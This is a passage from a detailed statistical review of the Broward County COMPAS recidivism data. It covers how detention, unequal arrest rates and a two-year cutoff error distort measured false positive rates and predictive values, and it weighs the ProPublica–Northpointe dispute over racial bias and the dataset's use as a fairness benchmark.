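Counting detained people as non-recidivists makes the tool look much worse than it is. Leaving them out gives the correct predictive value but too low a false positive rate, because most of them had high scores. The two-year file is closer to the second approach, since it excludes non-recidivists who spent too long in custody. If Broward held flagged black defendants more often than flagged white ones, the file would understate the false positive rate more for black defendants than for white defendants, and the recorded gap would be too small.

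Judges do not choose at random whom to hold. If they correctly hold the most dangerous of the high scorers, those they release will reoffend less often than the whole group would have, so the predictive value measured from the data will also be too low.

Detention also causes range restriction, meaning the sample covers a narrower range of scores than the population the tool is meant for. A tool can separate a 2 from a 9 more easily than a 4 from a 6, so losing many of the 9s and 10s makes its predictions look weaker. Bao and colleagues list this among the dataset's defects, though they found it hard to tell exactly how ProPublica had dealt with people in custody. For its survival models, ProPublica removed people from the group at risk while they were in jail or prison. This corrects for time lost to custody but cannot supply outcomes for people who were never free.

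Supervision can change outcomes too. Broward's staff recommended electronic monitoring for people with combined scores of 8 or higher, and the monitoring may have prevented some offences and exposed others. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures "extra-classificatory policies", meaning decisions that are separate from the prediction but affect the outcome it is tested against.

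### Whether arrest tracks offending equally by race

Comparisons between racial groups suffer most if police arrest offenders of one race more readily than offenders of another. Many researchers have assumed that arrests for violent crime mostly avoid this problem because officers have less discretion over serious offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this assumption with records that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI. They selected about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 that involved one victim and one offender, each either black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

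| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested, contrary to what many critics of arrest data would expect. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. For simple assault, police made an arrest in 26 percent of incidents in Memphis and 54 percent in the Nashville area. Within each area the rates for black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with black offenders and 5 percent of those with white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Broward is a single county, so differences between distant cities cannot affect its data, though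 differences between its local police forces could.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police agencies with more black offenders make fewer arrests per crime. The police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. After a regression adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, only small differences by the offender's race remained for assault, and a larger one for robbery. But the estimated effect of race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes were sampled, so the researchers warn against reading any single estimate as the effect of race.

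The 2021 paper also notes limits in its data. Some agencies may not submit incidents that end without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. The records put most Hispanic people in the white category, do not identify wrongful arrests, and leave out crimes that nobody reported. Florida is not among the 16 states in the data. The paper concludes that these records are of fairly limited use for correcting bias in risk assessment tools.

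Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) accounted for unreported crimes in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*. They used 11,145 incidents from a national survey of crime victims to estimate how likely police are to learn of a violent crime, given circumstances such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. They then weighted each crime in the police records by the inverse of that probability, so a crime that victims report half the time counts as two.

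Researchers estimated that police learned of 44 percent of violent offences by white offenders and 48 percent of those by black offenders. Police made arrests in 49 percent of the known cases involving white offenders and 37 percent of those involving black offenders. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an offence leads to an arrest, about 21 percent for white offenders and 17 percent for black offenders. The standard errors are 7 and 5 points, so the overall rates may not differ. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances, the only clear difference was for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 1.23 times as high for white offenders as for black offenders.

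For drug crime, the evidence points the other way. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. The outcome column in the two-year file combines drug offences, thefts, assaults and other offences, so findings about violent crime alone cannot show which group's reoffending the column misses more often.

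*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further, arguing that racial disparities in rearrest data reflect systemic bias rather than real risk, and that no evidence supports the presumption that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That claim is too strong for violent crime. The racial make-up of offenders that victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested, and the 2023 study attributes about 39 percent of the violent offences it covers to black offenders, well above the black share of the US population. But neither finding shows how often people who have already been arrested once will reoffend, which the Broward base rates are meant to measure.

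### How unequal arrest changes the rates

The original tables can show what is at stake. Suppose that a fifth of white reoffenders are never arrested, that COMPAS scored them like other white reoffenders, and that police arrest every black reoffender. The 966 recorded white recidivists are then four fifths of the true number, so about 242 more are hidden among the non-recidivists. COMPAS flagged 52 percent of them, or 126. Moving the 242 to the correct row changes the white rates:

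- False positive rate: (349 − 126) / (1,488 − 242) = 17.9 percent, down from 23.5.
- Positive predictive value: (505 + 126) / 854 = 73.9 percent, up from 59.1.

For black defendants, the false positive rate stays at 44.8 percent and the positive predictive value at 63.0 percent. The gap in false positive rates therefore widens from 21.4 to 27.0 points. The gap in predictive values reverses, since a flag is 4 points more reliable for black defendants in the recorded data but 11 points less reliable under these assumptions. The recorded data would then have understated the disadvantage to black defendants under both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's.

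This result remains after removing the late screenings, which added surplus recidivists because of the unequal two-year cutoff. Under the same assumptions, the false positive rate is then 20.1 percent for white defendants and 44.8 percent for black defendants, and the predictive values are 60.8 and 54.6 percent, respectively.

Other assumptions lead elsewhere:

| Assumption | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | Predictive value, black | Predictive value, white |
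|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 44.8% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| A fifth of white reoffenders hidden, with typical scores | 44.8% | 17.9% | 63.0% | 73.9% |
| A fifth of white reoffenders hidden, all with low scores | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| A fifth of black reoffenders hidden, with typical scores | 35.1% | 23.5% | 78.7% | 59.1% |
| A fifth of both groups hidden, with typical scores | 35.1% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 73.9% |

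If police miss mainly black reoffenders, as the arrest rates for robbery would suggest, the recorded data overstate the gap in false positive rates. Suppose police miss a fifth of white reoffenders. The true gap is then wider than the recorded gap only if they miss less than about 14 percent of black reoffenders. At about 15 percent, the predictive values for the two groups are equal, and above that a flag is again more reliable for black defendants. The gap in false positive rates would disappear only if police missed 32 percent of black reoffenders.

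Predictive values are so sensitive because hidden reoffenders with typical scores change them by a simple factor. If m is the share of reoffenders who are hidden, then

**true PPV = recorded PPV / (1 − m).**

Missing a fifth of reoffenders therefore makes the recorded predictive value a fifth too low. Fawkes and colleagues found a similar pattern in models tested on 14 fairness datasets. Comparisons of predictive values were the most fragile when the outcome was biased. The most robust measure was the share of each group that a model flags, which does not use the outcome.

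The scores assumed for people whose reoffending is hidden matter as much as the number of those people. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record, so someone the police rarely arrest tends to have both a lower score and a smaller chance of rearrest. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who thought three earlier arrests were a bad sign in a white man's record but meant little in a black man's, because police there arrested black men for trivial things. If lightly policed white defendants reoffend unnoticed, many of them may have had low scores, which could make the true gap in false positive rates narrower than the recorded one.

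Mistaken arrests have a different effect. If a tenth of the recorded black recidivists had not reoffended, and their scores resembled those of other people who did not reoffend, the black false positive rate would stay at 44.8 percent, but the predictive value would fall to 59.0 percent, level with the white one. Fawkes and colleagues also recalculated an earlier analysis of COMPAS on the assumption that every recording error is a false conviction, and the possible range of each rate changed considerably. They considered false convictions a less realistic assumption than missed offences.

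### How little bias can overturn a result

In their 2020 paper on hidden recidivists, Fogliato and colleagues kept the main analysis simple by assuming that nobody was wrongly arrested and that the records for black defendants were correct. They varied only the share of white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested.

One of their cases tests the common view that the disparity in error rates would disappear if both groups reoffended equally often. About 12 percent of all white defendants would have to be hidden reoffenders for the white reoffending rate to match the recorded black rate. The disparities were larger than in the recorded data for most of the ways COMPAS could have scored these hidden reoffenders. If their scores were typical, the white false positive rate in the two-year file would be about 16 percent, leaving a gap of more than 28 points between groups with identical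 base rates.

They also proved that counting white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested cannot narrow both error-rate gaps at once. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23.5 percent of these defendants. The gap in false negative rates narrows only if it flagged more than 52 percent, the share it flagged among recorded white recidivists. If the share was between those figures, both gaps are wider than they appear. This result assumes the black defendants' records are correct, since counting unrecorded black reoffenders could also narrow the gaps.

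The calibration result is more sensitive to hidden reoffending. In the recorded data, a standard statistical test finds no significant difference between the rearrest rates of black and white defendants with the same score (p = 0.49). The difference would become significant if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. That is the worst case, because the recorded rates already differ most at that score. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at any one score, 30 were still enough. A regression test of calibration was less sensitive, but once hidden reoffenders made up 7 percent of white defendants, it rejected calibration however they were distributed.

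How well the COMPAS score ranks people is also uncertain. In the recorded data, white recidivists outscore white non-recidivists in about 69 percent of random pairs. If 5 percent of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, the true figure could be anywhere from 63 to 76 percent, and if 12 percent did, from 51 to 84 percent. The ends of these ranges are unlikely because they require those defendants to have the highest or lowest scores of all white defendants recorded as non-recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues describe such bounds as probably too conservative.

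### Why cleaning the file cannot repair this

An analyst can delete late screenings and recalculate ages. They can also search again for misspelled names, because charges missed through random matching errors are still somewhere in the clerk's records. But an offence that nobody reported has no record to find. Every row of the table above is consistent with the same eight counts, so those counts can't be used to choose between the rows.

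In the 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate the missing offences from the file itself. They trained models to predict rearrest and applied two standard methods. The first assumes that some type of defendant is certain to reoffend, so if the models give the riskiest type an 87 percent chance of rearrest, the other 13 percent must be reoffenders who escaped arrest. The second assumes that a person's recorded characteristics fully determine whether they reoffend. With the same kind of model, the first method put the share of white reoffenders missing from the records at 13 percent and the second put it at 55 percent. For black reoffenders, the estimates were 7 and 44 percent. They blamed unrealistic assumptions and poorly performing models for the higher white figures, which they did not take as evidence of unequal policing.

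*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a predictor to a model can worsen predictions of the true outcome, here reoffending, even as it improves predictions of the proxy, here rearrest. For example, after accounting for the other predictors, a neighbourhood may be linked to more arrests but less crime because police patrol it heavily. A model trained on arrests would then raise residents' scores when it should lower them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) formally tests, on the COMPAS data, whether factors other than the score contribute to racial gaps in the time to recidivism. Policing could be one of those factors, since the data record only new charges.

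Evidence about unrecorded offences has to come from outside the dataset. Victim surveys can show how often crimes go unreported and whether this depends on the offender's race, but only where the victim saw the offender. They are of little use for drug offences and many burglaries. They also count crimes, whereas the outcome column counts people. If each offence independently has a 20 percent chance of leading to arrest, someone who commits one offence has an 80 percent chance of avoiding arrest, while someone who commits ten has an 11 percent chance. The finding that about one in five violent offences leads to an arrest therefore does not mean that four in five reoffenders are never arrested.

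Self-reports of offending track individuals, and researchers have found that adding them to official records gives a more accurate measure of violence and crime. The Pathways to Desistance project interviewed young people with serious offences in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, as they grew up. Studies using its data found no racial disparity in arrests. But its participants were much younger than most Broward defendants and were policed by different forces, and people may conceal offences from an interviewer.

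Neither source identifies which of the 1,488 white and 1,795 black defendants without a recorded offence reoffended. An auditor can use the sources to narrow the plausible range for the share of reoffenders who are hidden in each group, and put that range into calculations like those above. The sources give much less information about how COMPAS scored the hidden reoffenders, which determines whether the gap in false positive rates widens or narrows. A new study could interview defendants after their assessments and link their answers to their scores, but nobody can now add such interviews to data collected in 2016.

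## Whether the defects invalidate the fairness findings

Writers on COMPAS often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the tool made unequal errors in Broward County, that it is racially biased, and that a new fairness method works because it did well on ProPublica's data. Counting the errors is enough to show that they were unequal. Whether the tool is racially biased also depends on which measure of fairness one uses and on why the scores differ. Whether a new method works depends on how closely ProPublica's data resembles the situations where people would use the method.

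### The gap in error rates

ProPublica's critics found the same gap in their own calculations. In the regression sample, Flores and colleagues obtained false positive rates of 42 percent for black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. They objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, so they repeated the calculation counting only high scores as a flag, and the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent. They called this a somewhat different pattern. The gap shrank from 20 points to 9, but the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

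The known corrections do not remove the racial gap in false positive rates either. Barenstein's correction shows that the gap is 21.4 points in the two-year file with or without the late screenings, and plausible numbers of matching errors narrow it only slightly. But the gap is measured among people with no recorded new offence, so the true gap would be smaller if police missed far more black reoffenders than white ones. No version of the file can rule that out.

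Some of ProPublica's other statements about errors do not hold once the data are corrected. In a reply to Northpointe written for general readers, ProPublica argued that COMPAS had flagged too many black defendants and too few white ones. Among black defendants, COMPAS flagged 59 percent and 51 percent reoffended. Among white defendants, it flagged 35 percent and 39 percent reoffended. ProPublica added that the most likely error for a white defendant was therefore too low a score. Both statements depend on the base rate of reoffending, which the late screenings inflated.

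| | Black, two-year file | Black, corrected | White, two-year file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |
| Share recorded as recidivists | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Wrongly flagged | 805 | 805 | 349 | 349 |
| Wrongly scored low | 532 | 375 | 461 | 314 |

In the corrected file, false positives outnumber false negatives in both groups, though COMPAS flagged only slightly more white defendants than the number who had a recorded later offence. ProPublica's claim that the tool underestimated the number of white recidivists came from the sampling error. The correction strengthens its claim that the tool overestimated the number of black recidivists, because the gap between the share flagged and the share who reoffended grows from about 7 percentage points to 14.

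In the same reply, ProPublica also misdescribed its best-known figures. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45 percent of higher-risk black defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk white defendants. Those percentages are the shares of black and white non-recidivists who were flagged as higher risk. Among flagged defendants, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new offence, so the rate was higher for white defendants. Northpointe had accused ProPublica of confusing these two kinds of error. ProPublica denied it, but did confuse them in this passage.

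### Northpointe's objections and ProPublica's reply

Northpointe mainly argued that error rates of this kind have no practical value to the people who use the scores. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score reoffend and cannot apply an error rate calculated only for people who do not. According to Northpointe, an unbiased score will produce unequal error rates if the groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica agreed that higher rearrest rates would lead to more flags for black defendants, but replied that this was not the full explanation.

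The company's 37-page critique also contained many narrower objections, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered one by one. Later work on the data makes it possible to judge several of the objections.

| Northpointe's objection | ProPublica's reply | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Combining medium and high scores inflates the false positive rate | With only high scores, the disparity is three to one | The rates fall, but the ratio rises |
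| The deciles may come from different norm groups | The analysis used the risk labels that defendants actually received | The general recidivism scores fit several sets of cut-points |
| Different samples gave different results | The regression included only people with two years of data | It also included recidivists with less than two years |
| Time intervals overlap in the survival data | True of four people out of 10,985 | Too few to matter |

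Northpointe and ProPublica nearly discovered the cutoff error in their exchange about samples. Northpointe had noticed that predictive accuracy differed between ProPublica's samples. ProPublica defended the regression sample by saying that everyone in it had been followed for two years, but checking the screening dates would have shown that this was false.

Van Woerkom's reconstruction of the cut-points supports Northpointe's suspicion that the county's deciles did not all follow one scale. ProPublica's answer about norm groups is still a good one for an audit of what judges saw, because judges saw the label and not the norm group used to set it, but it is a poor one for an audit of the formula.

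ProPublica misinterpreted likelihood ratios when it replied that it had taken base rates into account. These ratios divide the share of recidivists who are flagged by the share of non-recidivists who are flagged. Multiplying a group's odds of recidivism by its ratio gives the odds among its flagged members. The ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, with or without the late screenings, so a flag is more informative about a white defendant. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores, but this does not follow because black defendants start from higher odds. In the two-year file, a flag raises the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for black defendants.

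Northpointe also called the comparison of true and false positive rates inconclusive. COMPAS flagged a higher share of black than white defendants among both non-recidivists (45 against 23 percent) and recidivists (72 against 52 percent). A tool that was just less accurate for black defendants would flag more of the non-recidivists and fewer of the recidivists. Northpointe plotted the two rates at every cutoff and found very similar curves for the two groups. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed the curves, which hid differences because a decile score can take only ten values.

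Even identical curves would not settle the matter, since each describes how well COMPAS ranks people within one group. Bao and colleagues point to work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on comparisons across groups. A simplified version needs only the yes-or-no flag. Pick a recidivist and a non-recidivist at random. Count the pair as correct if COMPAS flagged only the recidivist, as wrong if it flagged only the non-recidivist, and as half correct if it treated them alike. The average result is

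**0.5 + 0.5 × (share of recidivists flagged − share of non-recidivists flagged).**

| Recidivist | Non-recidivist | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 64% |
| White | White | 64% |
| Black | White | 74% |
| White | Black | 54% |

COMPAS distinguishes recidivists from non-recidivists equally well within each group, as Northpointe argued. But it is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing a white recidivist from a black non-recidivist, the disparity that concerned ProPublica. The cutoff error barely affects these results because they are calculated from the error rates alone.

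### The tests that Flores and colleagues preferred

Flores and colleagues raised the more basic objection that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe developed the general and violent recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica had removed those people from its sample. Flores and colleagues considered this enough to discredit the study. Rudin and colleagues also remark that Broward used a parole score to make pretrial decisions.

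This is a better criticism of the county than of ProPublica. Broward scored people before trial and gave the results to a judge, so an audit of what happened there has to use those scores. The objection does limit what the audit can show about COMPAS elsewhere, because a tool could make very unequal errors among people just arrested in Florida and less unequal ones among probationers in another state.

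Flores and colleagues also argued that higher average scores for black defendants are not evidence of bias if black defendants reoffend more often. Under the professional standards for psychological tests, bias is judged by whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group. Bao and colleagues, who are far more critical of risk assessment data, confirm that psychologists normally apply them, and across the full range of scores instead of at one cutoff. It was reasonable to expect ProPublica to discuss these standards. But a court cannot use a standard for accurate prediction to decide how to weigh the burden on people who would not have reoffended.

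Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's survival analysis, which tested whether scores predicted recidivism differently by race. ProPublica treated the difference it found as real, although the p-value was 0.0578, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time if there were no true difference. Flores and colleagues argued that even the usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for a sample of more than 10,000 people, and suggested 0.001. They were right that the evidence was weak, and their own regression found no significant difference of this kind.

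Their results for violent offences deserve the same scrutiny:

| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested for violence | Black defendants rearrested for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 22% | 27% |
| High | 38% | 47% |

Among people of the same age, sex and score, the odds of a violent rearrest were 1.24 times as high for black defendants. Flores and colleagues counted this as no evidence of bias because it was not statistically significant. But the fit statistics they published for the models with and without race imply a p-value of about 0.02, which passes the usual threshold and fails only a stricter one. If the difference is real, the violence score understates the risk of black defendants relative to white defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica alleged. (ProPublica's data on violence have sampling problems of their own, so the size of the difference is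 uncertain.)

### Age as an explanation

Rudin and colleagues reject ProPublica's regression as evidence of racial bias because it adjusted for age using only three broad bands. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fell in the same band, so if the black defendants within a band were younger than the white ones, part of the effect of age would appear as an effect of race.

To remove the effect of age more precisely, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their curve of the lowest raw scores at each age from everyone's score. They then trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. In the most accurate models, it reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506 raw points. They therefore proposed that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

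But a small gain in accuracy can hide a larger difference between groups. If half the people in the data are black and they score d points higher than others with the same record, leaving race out of the model adds about d²/4 to the mean squared error. Under these assumptions, the errors that Rudin and colleagues report for their four models imply a d of roughly 0.20 to 0.25 raw points. Deciles in the middle of Northpointe's composite scale are 0.2 points wide, so this difference is about one decile.

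The remaining difference does not show that COMPAS treats black defendants unfairly, because the score also uses answers about work, education and drug use, which Rudin and colleagues did not have and which may differ by race. Their analysis shows that ProPublica's model of age was too crude to establish an effect of race, but not that the remaining difference is negligible.

Rudin and colleagues also question the comparison of error rates. They consider a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for anyone else. Its false positive rate is about ten percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate is about ten points higher for white defendants. They add that a simple rule based on age and the number of prior offences is just as unequal as COMPAS. An error-rate gap can therefore arise from a public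 rule that contains no information about race.

The ten points do not show that age explains half of the 21-point gap in COMPAS, because the size of a gap depends partly on how many people a rule flags. With the same formula, COMPAS has a gap of only nine points when it flags just the high scores.

Rudin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the age rule, that the error rates cannot be evidence of unfairness because they are not adjusted for age or criminal history. They argue that ProPublica adjusted for both in its regression, so it must have considered a score based only on those two factors to be fair. But ProPublica did not need to hold that view, because a researcher can adjust for age to find out why scores differ and still object that people who do not reoffend bear unequal burdens.

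Rudin and colleagues suggest comparing error rates within each age group instead. This would show whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants of the same age differently, but not the effect of giving so much weight to youth. They acknowledge that any policy aimed at young people falls disproportionately on black defendants. They would prefer to replace COMPAS with a transparent model, so that people can openly debate the use of age.

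### What counts as racial bias

equivant has long treated the question of racial bias as settled. Its *Response to ProPublica* unequivocally rejects the conclusion of racial bias. Its *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* says that researchers have thoroughly debunked claims that such tools are racist, and notes that race is not an input. Its *Risk/Needs Assessments* lists racial bias among the myths about these tools. But the absence of race from the inputs does not settle the question, because the age rule does not use race either and its errors are unequal.

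Whether anyone has debunked the charge depends on what it means.

| Meaning of "biased by race" | Result in Broward | Effect of the cutoff error |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS wrongly flags one group more often | 45% of black and 23% of white non-recidivists flagged | None |
| A flag means a different risk in each group | Flagged black defendants reoffend more often, by 6 points in the corrected file | Understated the difference, at 4 points |
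| Black defendants score higher than similar white defendants | Yes in ProPublica's regression, but it handled age poorly | Apparently small |

Nobody disputes the numbers in the row about wrongful flags, only whether they amount to bias. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag people like them. Both questions concern the same counts, and in 2016 each side answered the one it thought mattered.

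More accurate records could not make the two sides agree, because the two measures cannot both be equal across groups while base rates differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) adds that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness, or maximise fairness and accuracy at the same time. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case, therefore presents the choice between definitions of fairness as political and moral. Rodà (2025) examines each side's arguments and evidence.

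The corrected file weakens the claim that COMPAS satisfies Northpointe's own standard. This does not support ProPublica's charge of bias against black defendants, because flagged white defendants reoffend less often than flagged black defendants. That charge has to rely on the error rates or on the disputed regression.

### The file as a benchmark

Much of the research that uses COMPAS data tests general methods for making predictions fairer rather than studying Broward County. Researchers train a model on the data with and without a new method, then report that the method reduced the gap between groups. Data quality matters differently for these studies because they use the dataset to represent real problems in general.

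Bao and colleagues advise against using the dataset as a fairness benchmark. They argue that doing so assumes that the recorded outcomes are true and that better results on the dataset mean better results in practice. Neither assumption holds for pretrial data. A judge may ignore even a perfectly fair prediction, and a jurisdiction may misuse the tool that produced it. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2015, for instance, the county recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the tool's guidelines prohibit this.

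Bao and colleagues also blame the way computer scientists publish. Conference reviewers may ask for another experiment, and authors then have less than a week to supply it. The COMPAS file is free, describes real people and lists their race. Once an influential paper has used the file, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out, so they repeat the paper's experiment even if that experiment was flawed.

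Cleaning the data would not prevent mistakes that come from haste and lack of context. Several times, one member of the group had reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for the defendant, because the dataset codes recidivism as "positive". Other papers describe bail as the favourable outcome, although many people cannot afford it and so stay in jail.

For researchers who only need to show that a method does what its mathematics promises, Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations, where the true outcomes are known. In the COMPAS data, a method can appear to succeed when it has failed. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of recorded recidivists in both groups, which satisfies a common fairness standard called equal opportunity. If a fifth of white reoffenders are missing from the records and the model flags only 30 percent of those, it really flags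 54 percent of white reoffenders (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30). If the records for black defendants are complete, it flags 60 percent of black reoffenders and so does not meet the standard.

Fabris and colleagues make the same distinction between fairness in the recorded data and fairness in what the data are supposed to measure. They question whether COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, the field's three most popular datasets, should serve as general-purpose benchmarks, and they recommend scepticism towards sweeping claims based on any of them. They also explain that researchers keep using such datasets because the data come from real human decisions, include protected characteristics, and have base rates that differ between groups. Using an existing dataset also reassures readers that the researchers did not invent data to suit their algorithm. Simulated data lack this advantage because the simulation's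 designer decides how they are generated.

As a remedy, they recommend choosing a dataset that fits the problem, and they documented 226 datasets to make the search easier. More than 100 of these had each appeared in only one of the articles they surveyed. For recidivism, the catalogue includes State Court Processing Statistics, Recidivism of Felons on Probation and records from the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. It also includes admissions and examination records for education, and patient data from many medical specialties.

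Switching datasets does not guarantee better data. German Credit, with 35 uses, consists of loans from 1973 to 1975. Many researchers, misled by its documentation, thought they could identify each borrower's sex, but one code covers single men as well as women who are married, divorced or separated. The corrected version released in 2019 still combines these two groups. Adult has a replacement built from more recent census data. Other criminal justice datasets may have fewer clerical errors than COMPAS, but any that record arrests will also miss offences that never led to an arrest.

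Some researchers keep using the COMPAS file for narrow technical comparisons, and there is a reasonable case for this. If two algorithms try to minimise the same fairness gap on the same data, the comparison can show which one optimises better even if the data contain errors, and a familiar file makes the result easy to reproduce. Papers should warn readers that such a comparison supports no conclusion about courts. Even the technical result may depend on how the data were prepared, since fairness rankings changed considerably when Simson and colleagues varied the preparation of another dataset. Boxer and colleagues offered a partial compromise by planting known biases in data built from COMPAS to check whether their method found them.

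Bao and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon criminal justice data altogether. They ask researchers to work with people who know the courts, improve documentation, and test how badly an algorithm fails when its assumptions are slightly wrong. The defects in this file would be useful for such tests. For example, researchers could take a method said to tolerate unreliable outcomes, train it with and without the late screenings, and test both versions on the corrected records.

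### Papers from 2026 that use the data

The cutoff error affects a paper only if it uses the two-year outcomes and a measure that depends on the base rate. It can therefore affect audits of predictive value and calibration, but not audits of COMPAS's false positive rate. Three works from 2026 show how much the effect can vary.

Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the AI Fairness 360 version of COMPAS, and the data preparation it describes would not remove late screenings. Removing them would raise the paper's measure of total unfairness by 11 percent if the model's mean squared error stayed the same. But removing them would also lower the recidivism rate, and a rarer outcome tends to have a smaller error. If the error fell in proportion to the variance of the outcome, total unfairness would rise by only about 5 percent.

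*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* uses 60,789 observations, many of them from probation. These cannot come from the two-year file, which has 7,214 people and no probation cases, so the paper had no faulty cutoff to correct. Its weakness is that it probably pools three separate scales.

Ferrara's doctoral thesis includes statistical parity tests of a model trained on the two-year file. These tests do not use the outcomes of the people tested, but the model learned from recorded outcomes. If the training data included the late screenings, the model will flag too many people, which may change the differences between groups.

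Readers can often tell from the number of records whether a paper corrected the cutoff. Datasets of 7,214 or 6,172 records still include the late screenings, while Barenstein's correction leaves 6,216. Allen Downey's analysis of women's scores, updated in 2025, uses all 7,214 people and bases its conclusion on predictive value, so its percentages are too high, but the conclusion probably holds. If a paper gives no count, a base rate of about 45 percent suggests that it used the uncorrected file, and about 36 percent suggests the corrected one.
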